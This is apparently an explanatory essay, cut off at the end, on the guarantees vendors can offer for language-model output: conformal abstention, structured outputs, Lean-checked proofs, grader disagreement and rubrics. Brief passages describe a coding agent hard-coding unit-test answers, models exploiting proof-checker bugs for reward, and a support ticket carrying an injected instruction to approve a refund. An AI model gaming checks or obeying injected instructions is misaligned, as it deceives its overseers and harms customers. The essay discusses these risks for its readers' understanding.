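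How useful a set of answers is depends on who receives it. A doctor can use a list of three possible diagnoses, but a support employee who gets three versions of a ticket summary has to read the ticket to choose between them, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

### Declining to answer

The third design gives one complete answer or none. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, have the model answer each question several times, then ask it which answers agree. The answer that agrees with the most others becomes the candidate, and the number of agreeing answers is its score. If the score is below a threshold, the system replies "I don't know".

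Calibration requires questions with known answers. The procedure chooses the lowest threshold for which

(1 + number of calibration questions answered wrongly) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 500 questions and a 10% allowance, the system may answer at most 49 wrongly. In tests with Google's Gemini Pro, the method stayed within its limits. On a dataset with long answers, it abstained much less often than methods based on the probabilities of the model's words. On short trivia answers, the two approaches did about equally well. The paper acknowledges that checking for agreement between answers cannot catch a false answer that the model gives every time.

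The promise is also easy to misread. It limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, and a question the system declines counts as a success. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the system answers 500 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. This meets the limit, but 10% of the answers users received were wrong. If the system had answered only 200 questions, 50 wrong answers would have been 25% of its answers. In general, the error rate among answers can be as high as the promised rate divided by the share of questions answered. Users see only the answers, so the higher rate is what matters to them.

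Several papers from 2026 aim to directly limit the error rate among the answers a system gives. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses the calibration questions the system would answer at each threshold to calculate an upper confidence bound on its error rate, then picks the threshold that answers the most questions while keeping the bound under the limit. *I-CALM* (2026) does this with the exact binomial bound and the model's stated confidence. Because it tries many thresholds, it needs a correction like the one for choosing among many prompts. If the system answers 250 calibration questions and gets 12 wrong, the 95% bound is about 7.7% for a threshold fixed in advance, but nearly 10% if the vendor tried 20 thresholds and used the Bonferroni correction.

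*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a confidence score alone does not give a guarantee of this kind, however well it separates right answers from wrong ones. But a better score lets the system answer more questions at the same error rate. To find a better score, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, measure how much the parts of the network that store facts change the model's internal representation of the text as it writes. A large change in a familiar direction suggests that the model is using stored facts, while a small or unusual change suggests a guess.

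Their method starts from the share of questions that the deployer wants the system to answer. This fixes the threshold, by the same quantile rule as before. A second formula then gives a lower bound on the share of those answers that are correct:

(share of correct answers kept) ÷ (share of questions answered + 1/(n + 1)) × (accuracy on the calibration set).

Suppose the model gets half of 500 calibration questions right, and the deployer wants it to answer half of all questions. If the threshold keeps three quarters of the correct answers, the bound is 0.75 ÷ 0.502 × 0.5, or about 75%.

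In tests of small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on six datasets, when the system answered rather than abstaining, it was correct 75% of the time on average, more often than with the other confidence scores tested. The new score was far better than the others at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on questions about common misconceptions, but barely better on commonsense questions.

A careful buyer might also object that the formula treats accuracy on the calibration set as the model's true accuracy, so a lucky calibration set can make the bound too high. Another objection is that the method needs access to the model's internal workings, which a deployer renting a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic does not have. For these models, only the developer could offer such a score.

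### Who gets the average

The guarantees in all three designs hold on average over questions. Like a limit on the overall failure rate, they can hold even when the tool does badly on long email chains. Employees who handle those chains would then get summaries that carry a 90% guarantee but are wrong far more than 10% of the time.

Statisticians call coverage marginal if it holds on average and conditional if it holds for a particular group or question. Cherian and colleagues found a large gap between the two when they had GPT-3.5 write biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. With a single threshold for everyone, biographies of obscure people exceeded the promised error limit more often than those of famous people. This is unfortunate because readers are less likely to notice a mistake about someone obscure.

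*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports the same pattern in forecasts of Alzheimer's progression that do not involve a language model. The forecasts were right more often than promised for most patients, whose progression was easy to predict, and less often than promised for some high-risk groups. These errors cancelled out, so the overall rate appeared to meet the promise.

Ideally, the promise would hold for every possible question. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that no method can achieve this exactly with limited data unless it makes strong assumptions. The calibration set probably does not contain the exact question a user will ask, so it contains no direct evidence of how often the model gets that question wrong. To be safe for every question, a method would have to delete nearly everything.

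Cherian and colleagues settle for groups. The deployer names them in advance, for example by medical topic or by where the question came from. The method then fits a threshold that depends on the groups a question belongs to, so that for every group G

P(the filtered answer is acceptable | the question is in G) = 1 − α.

If the groups do not overlap, this is much like calibrating each one separately, but the method also works for overlapping groups. In the biography experiment, it held the error rate close to the target for both famous and obscure people by keeping more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

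Only groups that someone has named are protected, and each needs enough calibration examples. If 5% of tickets are long chains, the vendor's 500 will include about 25. With a 10% allowance, the threshold for them would be the 24th smallest of 25 scores, and the coverage achieved would have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. With fewer than nine examples, the rule gives no threshold at all. The Alzheimer's study had a similar limit. Its corrections brought coverage up to the promised level for every high-risk group except the rarest, which had fewer than 20 calibration patients, and some very rare combinations.

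Cherian and colleagues also have a method that adjusts the guarantee to suit each answer. It chooses a probability low enough to keep about 70% of the answer's claims, and shows the user that probability that the remaining claims are all true. For GPT-3.5's answer to a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting almost the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. The probabilities are calibrated, so between 70% and 80% of the answers labelled in that range are free of false claims. On the medical questions, the labels ranged from 50% to 85%.

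This form of the guarantee seems the most useful to an employee reading a ticket summary, who can trust a summary marked 85% more than one marked 55% and check the second. It is harder to put in a contract, because the vendor promises only that its labels are accurate, not that the summaries will reach any particular level of quality. The customer could also ask for a minimum share of summaries with labels above a set level, for example 80%.

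### The grader's idea of "correct"

In a conformal guarantee, "correct" means whatever was counted as correct when the calibration set was graded. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective statements as correct and unverifiable ones as incorrect. In Cherian and colleagues' medical experiment, GPT-3.5 was used to check whether a reference answer supported each claim, and a language model had written many of the reference answers. A "90% guarantee" in that experiment means a 90% chance that GPT-3.5 would find no unsupported claims, not a 90% chance that a doctor would find no errors. Li and colleagues accepted an answer if a program rated it similar enough to the reference. When they made that test stricter, the minimum risk level rose for the same models.

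Random mistakes in grading tend to make a tool too cautious. *IntroConformal* (2026) tested this on a filter for a model that describes images by randomly flipping a share of the calibration labels. With 15% of labels flipped, the system's abstention rate rose from 25% to 77%, while its true error rate fell from 5.4% to under 0.1%. *SCOPE* (2026), which calibrates language models that judge which of two answers is better, found that many of these judges abstained on almost every comparison when 20% of labels were flipped. Most of the outputs a decent system accepts are correct, so random flips mark more correct outputs as wrong than wrong outputs as correct. The system then appears worse than it is, and calibration sets a stricter threshold.

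Grading mistakes that all go one way are more dangerous. If graders tend to accept a certain kind of error, the calibration set will contain too few failures and the threshold will be too loose. The method can't detect this, because the guarantee will appear to hold on a test set marked by the same graders. Suppose the ticket vendor's reviewers read the customers' messages but never open the attachments. A summary that gets the amount on an attached invoice wrong will then count as correct toward the promised 90%.

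## Outputs that a machine can check

The ticket vendor could catch some wrong invoice amounts without a reviewer. If the tool copied each invoice into a record with fixed fields, a program could check that the lines add up to the total in every record instead of a sample. Such checks allow the vendor to give a deterministic guarantee, either by making certain errors impossible while the model is writing or by letting the model write freely and releasing only the outputs that pass.

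### Blocking errors as the model writes

Programs often exchange records in a format called JSON, which pairs the name of each field with a value. A schema lists the fields a record must have and the kind of value each can hold. Suppose the vendor wants every summary to have a problem and a status, and the status must be "open", "waiting" or "closed". This record is valid:

```json
{"problem": "Printer stops after one page", "status": "open"}
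```

A model that gets these instructions in plain English will usually follow them, but it may sometimes add a greeting or make up a fourth status. A technique called constrained decoding prevents this:

1. Before the model starts, software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that describes every text the schema allows.
2. At each step, the software uses the grammar and the text so far to work out which tokens could come next in a valid record.
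3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. It chooses one of the remaining tokens in the usual way, and repeats until the record is complete.

Suppose the model is about to fill in the status field. It gives "resolved" a probability of 0.50, "closed" 0.30, "open" 0.10 and "waiting" 0.02, and other words share the remaining 0.08. Only "closed", "open" and "waiting" are valid, and their probabilities add up to 0.42. Once everything else is excluded, "closed" has a probability of 0.30 ÷ 0.42, or 71%, "open" has 24% and "waiting" has 5%. The model is then certain to choose a valid status, though it may still be the wrong one.

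OpenAI's 2024 announcement *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports results from the company's own test of complicated schemas. An older model, gpt-4-0613, matched the schema less than 40% of the time. Training raised a newer model's rate to 93%, and constrained decoding raised it to 100%.

### What the developers promise about format

OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, a guide for programmers, promises that when the feature is on, every response will match the schema the programmer supplies. Since OpenAI warrants to businesses that its services match their documentation, this may be the firmest promise about output in its standard terms. But the guide lists exceptions. The model may refuse a request for safety reasons, or reach a length limit and stop mid-record.

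Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists the same two exceptions and adds a third, that the model may change the capitalisation of a value from a fixed list. A program that expects "Conversation topic 3" might receive "Conversation Topic 3" and fail to recognise it. Software can detect refusals and cut-off records because both companies flag them, but nothing flags a change in capitalisation. Anthropic also charges for refusals and returns them with the status code for success, so an uptime measure based on status codes would count refusals as handled requests.

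All three leading developers support only part of the schema language. OpenAI can enforce a minimum and maximum for a number as the model writes. Anthropic can't, so most of its software libraries remove the limits from the schema, mention them in the field's description instead, and in some cases check the finished response. If the minimum refund is $0, a library that checks the response will catch a refund of −$20 after the model writes it, while OpenAI's method prevents the model from writing it. Google's *Structured outputs* warns that the service may reject very large or deeply nested schemas. This limitation is fairly harmless because a customer will probably discover it while building the product.

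Forcing a model into a format can make its answers worse. Castillo, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, found that Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lower with constrained decoding than when it wrote freely. That model is now very old, so the size of the effect is probably a poor guide to current models. Castillo also found that Google's Python library did not keep the fields in the order the programmer had chosen, so a model might have to write its answer before the reasoning meant to produce it.

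OpenAI now returns fields in the order the schema lists them. Anthropic puts required fields first, so a programmer who requires an answer but makes the explanation optional will get the answer before the explanation. The order should matter less for models that reason before they start writing the record.

A schema can also force a model to invent a value. If the schema requires an amount and the ticket doesn't mention one, the model still has to write a number. OpenAI warns that models may hallucinate when the input is unrelated to the schema, and suggests telling the model what to return in such cases. A schema can also allow an empty value.

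Even when the input does fit, a valid record can be wrong. Anthropic's guide has an example invoice for two widgets at $150 each and a setup fee of $200, which comes to $500. The following record satisfies the guide's schema for invoices:

```json
{
  "invoice_number": "12345",
  "date": "2024-01-15",
  "total_amount": 50.00,
  "line_items": [
    {"description": "widget", "quantity": 2, "unit_price": 150.00},
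    {"description": "setup fee", "quantity": 1, "unit_price": 200.00}
  ],
  "customer_name": "Acme Corp"
}
```

Every field is there and has the right type, but the total is $50. A program that adds up the lines would reject this record. It would accept one that gave a widget's price as $100 and the total as $400, because those numbers are consistent. For this reason, Google advises customers to check the values themselves.

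### Letting the model guess and checking the result

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But if someone proposes a group, a program can check it by looking up only 44,850 pairs of people.

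If the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong answer, the user will receive only real groups, whatever method the language model uses to propose them, including guessing. Corrêa and colleagues relied on such a checker, a separate program, to verify language models' plans. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one right answer, which the checker will pick out.

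A checker that accepts even a small share of wrong answers is much less useful. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts by the same model, it accepts 100 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 15% of what the user receives is wrong. The guarantee depends more on the checker when the model is worse. If only 1% of attempts are right, about two thirds of the accepted answers are wrong.

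### Proofs checked in Lean

Mathematicians have some of the best automatic checkers. Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving that code is correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in Lean. A fairly small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules.

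Anthropic used Lean in November 2026 for its proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about two quantities that can be computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms when written out in full. *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the determinant can be computed with shortcuts, so the work grows only roughly as a fixed power of the table's size. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent has no such shortcut using only addition and multiplication.

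*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Lean version has 324 files and roughly 73,000 lines. Nobody has to read them all to know that the formal theorem is true, because Lean's kernel has checked each step. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, also with a Lean version. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Lean certifies the proofs well beyond what mathematicians would normally demand of a journal paper.

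Lean's value was also clear after OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, fewer than half of them with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), OpenAI has since retracted three because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean version.

A user still has to run the check properly. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the mathematician behind the Xena blog to look at the 13 million lines of code. His computer ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean also lets a writer fill a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", or add an axiom that assumes what the proof was supposed to show. Lean's Comparator tool checks a proposed proof against the theorem and a list of permitted axioms. It can also run a second kernel, which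 helps because the main one had a bug that affected its soundness.

Such bugs matter more when AI systems write the proofs. In slides from 2026, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) is very good at finding backdoors in proof checkers. A human mathematician would probably never come across an obscure kernel bug, but a model rewarded for every accepted proof might learn to exploit one.

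### Verified programs and unit tests

Lean can check programs too. LambdaClass' *If It Compiles, It Is Correct* describes the method, in which a programmer specifies what the program should do, proves that the code meets the specification, and then turns the code into a working program. Suppose the support desk specifies that a program for calculating refunds must never give a negative refund or one larger than what the customer paid. A proof would establish this for every possible order. NASA JPL's *Zero-Axiom Policy* describes L4YAML, a project for the YAML data format in which every function is proved to eventually finish. The project adds no axioms to Lean's own, so its guarantees are as strong as Lean's kernel.

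Most programmers rely on unit tests instead. A unit test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Passing ten tests shows that the refund program handles those ten orders correctly. If the vendor tested 300 random orders and found no mistakes, the rule of three would support a failure rate of at most about 1%. But programmers usually choose their tests by hand, so this bound doesn't apply. A program could even pass all ten tests by storing the ten orders with their answers, and a coding agent judged by those tests has an incentive to write such a program.

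The table ranks these checks by how much a pass establishes, with the strongest first.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checked in Lean | The formal theorem is true | It may not be the theorem the user wanted |
| Verified program | The program meets its specification for every input | The specification may leave something out, and other software or hardware may fail |
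| Unit tests | The program gives the expected results for the tested inputs | It may fail on any other input |
| Schema check | The record has the right fields and types of value | Any of the values may be false |

AI systems can now produce verified code in large amounts. De Moura's slides describe ten AI agents that built a small special-purpose programming language in a weekend, with proofs that its optimisations are correct. The agents proved all 52 theorems and left no gaps. Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's theorem are a much bigger example. However, people tend to publicise their successes, and a vendor would need to know how often such attempts fail before promising verified programs on demand.

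### Proving the wrong thing

The support desk's specification says that a refund must never be negative or more than the customer paid. A program that always refunds nothing meets it. The desk forgot to specify that customers with a valid claim should get their money back, and Lean can't detect that omission. Nobody knows how to write a full specification for a ticket summary at all.

Mathematicians make similar slips. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is 3 or more. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement but would reject any proof of it. A slip that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean could accept a proof of the wrong theorem. According to Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech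 Thoughts* (2026), mistakes in translating a theorem into Lean are a bigger problem than bugs in Lean itself.

Reading the formal statement can be a lot of work. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did, but a reader who saw only that it passed Lean's check might assume so.

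The written explanation may also be wrong when the theorem is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false argument for the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a correct proof with the right factors. Lean accepted that proof, but it had not checked the original argument.

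Bastounis and colleagues found subtler differences between OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and its Lean version. For example, one estimate in the paper assumes control of four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five. They say the Lean code doesn't establish that the paper is right, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong. They also argue that no computer program can faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean, though an expert can still compare one paper with its code. *FaithSieve* (2026) applies the same caution to individual steps, treating a Lean proof as good evidence for a step only if the formal statement matches the claim in the text.

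### Correct if it arrives

A sound checker doesn't guarantee that a model will find an answer. Computer scientists have been trying for decades to settle whether P equals NP (roughly, whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve). Lean could check a proof, but nobody had found one by 3 December 2026. Computational Complexity tells readers who expect AI to settle the question soon, "don't hold your breath", but Aaronson wrote in late November that he had no idea whether a proof would come the next day or in a year.

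A vendor can therefore promise that every answer it releases is correct, but it can only promise to provide an answer for a certain percentage of requests. A contract for refund programs might include a deterministic promise that every program delivered will meet the agreed specification, and a statistical promise that the vendor will deliver a program within a day for at least 90% of requests. Without the statistical promise, the vendor could fulfill the contract without delivering any programs.

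### Extending proofs to the outside world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose extending such checks from what an AI system writes to what it does. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

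Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump. The world model would describe how each dose changes a patient's blood sugar. The specification might set a maximum probability of dangerously low blood sugar, and the verifier would have to prove that the system's doses keep the probability within that limit.

Nobody can prove the world model correct. A doctor can't define a patient as exactly as a mathematician can define a matrix, and the proof may not hold for someone whose body reacts in a way the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is relative to the model, but they reply that the model doesn't have to be exact, because it can include its own uncertainty. For instance, it could allow for a range of reactions to each dose, and the proof would have to cover the whole range. Experts could also inspect the model and argue about its assumptions.

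This reply seems fairly convincing for insulin, since doctors have a lot of data on how bodies respond to it. It is less convincing for an agent that writes to thousands of customers. A model that allowed for every way those customers might respond would be so broad that the verifier could probably prove very little about the agent.

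## Why open-ended tasks resist guarantees

A machine can check an output only if someone has written a rule that separates good outputs from bad ones, and nobody has such a rule for advice, emails or research reports. A developer could give four reasons for refusing to guarantee such work: there is no answer key, expert graders disagree, nobody can list in advance the requests users will make, and computer scientists have proved that every language model hallucinates. Disagreement among graders is probably the strongest reason, and the proof is a very weak one.

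### No answer key

*Generation Space Size* (Yu, Jabbar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "generation space" for the set of all correct outputs for a prompt. "What is the fastest land animal?" has one correct answer, apart from differences in wording, while "Name a land animal" has many. "Write an email to Dan" has too many to count, but "Write an email" clearly has even more, since it allows every email to Dan as well as emails to everyone else.

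A program can grade answers to "What is the fastest animal?" by comparing each one with a stored answer. In *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis*, Imajo, Hirano and colleagues (2025) tried to build a similar answer key for questions with many good answers, such as "What is renewable energy?" Three Japanese-language models generated a million short answers to each of 50 questions. The researchers filtered out likely errors and kept 1,000 answers per question as references. A new answer scores well if its short runs of characters are common in the references and it contains certain key terms.

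The scores correlated strongly with grades from GPT-4o, so the method is a cheap way to rank models. It is a poor basis for a promise about a single answer, because its "truthfulness" score measures how common the wording is, and a correct answer in unusual words loses points. The method also relies on answers of about 100 characters, whereas two good research memos on the same subject may share very few sentences.

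A large generation space also undermines methods that measure a model's confidence by asking the same question several times. If a model gives five different dates for someone's birthday, at least four are wrong, but five different emails to Dan may all be fine. Yu and colleagues tested whether eight measures, most of them designed to detect uncertainty or hallucination, could identify which of two prompts had more correct outputs. The best result on any of five small models was about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Software therefore can't reliably determine whether varied answers come from the model's uncertainty or from the openness of the question.

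Without an answer key, a vendor can't compare outputs to correct answers automatically, but it can pay people to grade a sample. People can recognise an acceptable email without a list of all the acceptable ones, though they don't always agree on which ones are.

### Graders who disagree

In OpenAI's GDPval test, professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) scores each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if they prefer the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is one minus the difference between them. On average, two experts agreed 70.8% of the time by this measure, and an expert and OpenAI's automated grader agreed 65.7% of the time. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because a grader who called every comparison a tie would score at least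 50%.

Physicians disagree about medical answers too. HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, grades replies in 5,000 health conversations against 48,562 criteria written by physicians. To test how well graders agree, 186 physicians marked whether replies met 34 shared criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed these 60,896 marks in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* and found that physicians disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. They mostly agreed on clearly good or bad replies and disagreed on borderline ones.

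Experts may also disagree with their own earlier judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reviewed the same borderline breast biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement in its grades comes from individual physicians being inconsistent.

These splits limit how precise a promise can be. About 77% of the HealthBench marks were "met", and 94% of cases had exactly two graders. If all of them had two, the failure rate would be:

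- about 12%, if a case fails only when both physicians say so
- about 23%, if each physician's mark counts equally
- about 34%, if one physician's objection is enough.

A promise of "at most 3% failures" means very little if the rule for settling split votes can change the measured failure rate by 22 percentage points. The contract has to state the rule, and the promised level has to allow for disagreement.

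A larger panel solves part of the problem. Physicians varied in strictness, and Borgohain and Mariathas' figures imply that a typical physician's pass rate was about 7 percentage points away from the average. If each side of a contract hired one physician, the two physicians' pass rates would typically differ by about 9 points. Averaging over 20 physicians would reduce the error from strictness to about 1.5 points. All these gaps should be smaller for a tool that rarely fails. But the average still reflects only that panel's views, and a panel with different training might disagree. The statistical corrections for LLM judges have the same limit, since they treat the human grades as the truth.

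Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 28% of cases when a question left out information that the answer depended on, compared with 13% when nothing was uncertain. They also split on only 13% when medicine itself had no settled answer. A vendor could therefore avoid some disputes by having its tool ask for missing details, but not most of them, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

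Using a language model as the only grader would make grades more consistent, but not necessarily more correct. On HealthBench, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians, where 1 is perfect, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 when it repeated the check. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698, slightly above the physicians' own 0.672. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) cites another set of medical tests in which a jury of models agreed with clinicians slightly more than clinicians agreed with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas think this is probably because models are more consistent than people, not because they have better judgment.

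Models also have biases as graders. An answer's length can sway them, which is why *InclusionMed* (2026) reports length-adjusted scores for a version of HealthBench aimed at clinicians. They may favour work that resembles their own. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, which was based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's own stronger models. When comparing two answers, a model may favour whichever comes first. A vendor can test for this by swapping their order and counting how often the verdict changes.

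The choice of LLM judge can matter more than the promised level. *EvidenceAgentBench* reports that changing the judge model on one wellness benchmark moved the pass rates of three out of four models by 9 to 22 percentage points. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on some types of criteria but not on others, so no single adjustment could convert one judge's scores into the other's. A contract that relies on an LLM judge should name the judge's exact version and instructions, just as it names the model snapshot that performs the task.

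### Requests nobody can list

People ask a general assistant about almost anything. According to figures that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health as of early 2026, and health made up just over 5% of all messages.

A developer could measure the average quality of a model's replies without listing every possible request, by drawing a random sample of last month's conversations and having experts grade the replies. But that average would mix recipes with tax questions, so an accounting firm would learn almost nothing from it about how well the model answers tax questions.

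Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for a customer's own requests. *ClinConsensus* (2026) notes that models generated most of HealthBench's conversations. GDPval's tasks come from real professional work, but their instructions are unusually complete. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length by removing context, which made them more like the prompts busy people often write. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts because it struggled to work out what the task required.

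Even a perfect sample only supports an average-case promise. If P(x) is the share of requests that are x, and F(x) is the chance that the tool fails on x, an average-case promise of 3% means

Σ P(x) × F(x) ≤ 3%, summed over all requests.

A worst-case promise of 3% means that F(x) ≤ 3% for every possible request x. This is much stronger than a promise about the average, because common easy requests can't make up for rare hard ones. The gap between average and worst-case performance can be large. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than average, and that models were unreliable in emergencies.

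An average-case promise assumes that users aren't trying to make the tool fail, so it may not hold when some of them are hostile. Suppose the ticket summariser fails on one ordinary ticket in 10,000, and that one way to cause a failure is to end the ticket with an instruction to record the refund as approved. Someone who discovers this can send 500 such tickets in an afternoon, and the tool may fail on all of them. A test on 3,000 ordinary tickets would probably have found no failures. A bigger sample wouldn't help much, because it would still contain the tickets that ordinary customers write, not the ones an attacker would choose.

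The vendor could exclude hostile tickets from the promise, but the two sides would have to agree on which tickets were hostile. It could also promise a certain failure rate against a fixed collection of known attacks. That rate is useful, but it is an average over those attacks and gives no assurance about a new one. To cover every input, the vendor needs a safeguard that works regardless of what the ticket contains, such as software that prevents the tool from approving refunds at all.

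### The proof that hallucination is inevitable

In January 2024, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli proved in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can be free of hallucination. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

Imagine a table with a row for every possible model and a column for every possible question. The rows include each model at every stage of its training. Here is the top corner, for questions that have the answer A or B:

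| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **A** | B | A |
| Model 2 | B | **B** | A |
| Model 3 | A | A | **A** |
| Correct answer | B | A | B |

The last row reverses the answers on the diagonal, shown in bold. Model 1 is therefore wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. If the questions allow more than two answers, every model can be made wrong infinitely often by choosing a correct answer to question n that differs from the answers of models 1 through n. Model 3 is then wrong on question 3 and on every question after it.

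The proof is valid, but it depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that each question has exactly one correct output, that any other output counts as a hallucination, and that the model learns only from examples of questions and answers. Above all, the correct answers are chosen to contradict the models. The theorem shows that for any model there is some set of "truths" that it would get wrong. It gives no reason to think that the truth about refund policies or birthdays is arranged this way.

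Xu and colleagues also give more concrete examples, such as listing every n-letter string that can be made from two letters. The list doubles with each extra letter, and for 50 letters it has more than 10¹⁵ entries, so no existing model could write it out. But few customers will ask for it, and a reply that the list is too long is not a hallucination in any sense that matters to them.

The paper acknowledges that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but argues that a useful model must answer some unfamiliar questions and that any such answer would be wrong in some imaginable world. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, works out what abstention can achieve. When asked whether a statement follows from the usual axioms of arithmetic, a program that always gives some response can avoid every error by sometimes abstaining, but it can't say "yes"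 to every statement the axioms prove and "no" to every one they disprove. For arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a program can answer all such questions correctly. The limit therefore depends on the subject, and Imamura stresses that the theorem does not estimate how often real models hallucinate.

A set of questions can be infinite and still almost never come up. Suppose people pick whole numbers at random, choosing 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth of the time and so on. Infinitely many numbers are greater than 20, but the chance of picking one of them is about one in a million. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, use this point to answer Xu and colleagues. They allow each question to have a set of acceptable answers, which suits open-ended tasks better, and show that every model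 can still fail on infinitely many questions. They also prove that with enough good training data, the probability of a failure can be made as small as anyone likes.

The proof by Suzuki and colleagues requires an enormous amount of training data. It uses a program that memorises its training examples, so nearly every likely question has to appear among them. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. The researchers aim to show that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the training method and not the diagonal argument. They don't suggest that anyone should build such a program.

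They seem to be right. The theorem rules out a promise that a general-purpose model will answer every conceivable question correctly, which no customer needs, but it doesn't rule out a promise of at most 3% errors on support tickets. It also doesn't explain why open-ended tasks are harder to cover than others, because it applies equally to questions with one right answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, prove a related result and describe two "escape routes", one of which is to give the model access to outside information. Xu and colleagues likewise accept that their main theorem does not apply to models with such access.

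### Splitting quality into items

When a task has no single right answer, one option is to grade outputs against a rubric, a list of specific things that a good output should or should not do. It is easier for a grader to say whether a research memo names its sources than to give the memo a mark out of ten, which requires deciding what matters and how much.

In *RubricsTree* (2026), which grades AI health assistants, splitting quality into yes-or-no items raised an automated grader's agreement with six medical experts from 0.43 to 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But a yes-or-no item can still be vague. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the example "does not overstate certainty", which leaves a person or a model to decide what counts as overstating.

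A benchmark's scoring rule matters as much as its items. HealthBench adds points for good features and subtracts them for bad ones, so strengths elsewhere in a reply can offset a serious fault. ClinConsensus is stricter because strong points can't offset missing ones. The stricter method makes more sense for a guarantee if some faults would make the output unusable.

A rubric also has to penalise content that does not belong. If it only rewards a memo for covering certain points, a tool can score well with a long memo that covers everything and includes made-up claims. *EvidenceAgentBench* describes two medical benchmarks in which penalties for unsupported additions accounted for most of the difference between the leading models.

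### Comparing the work with a professional's

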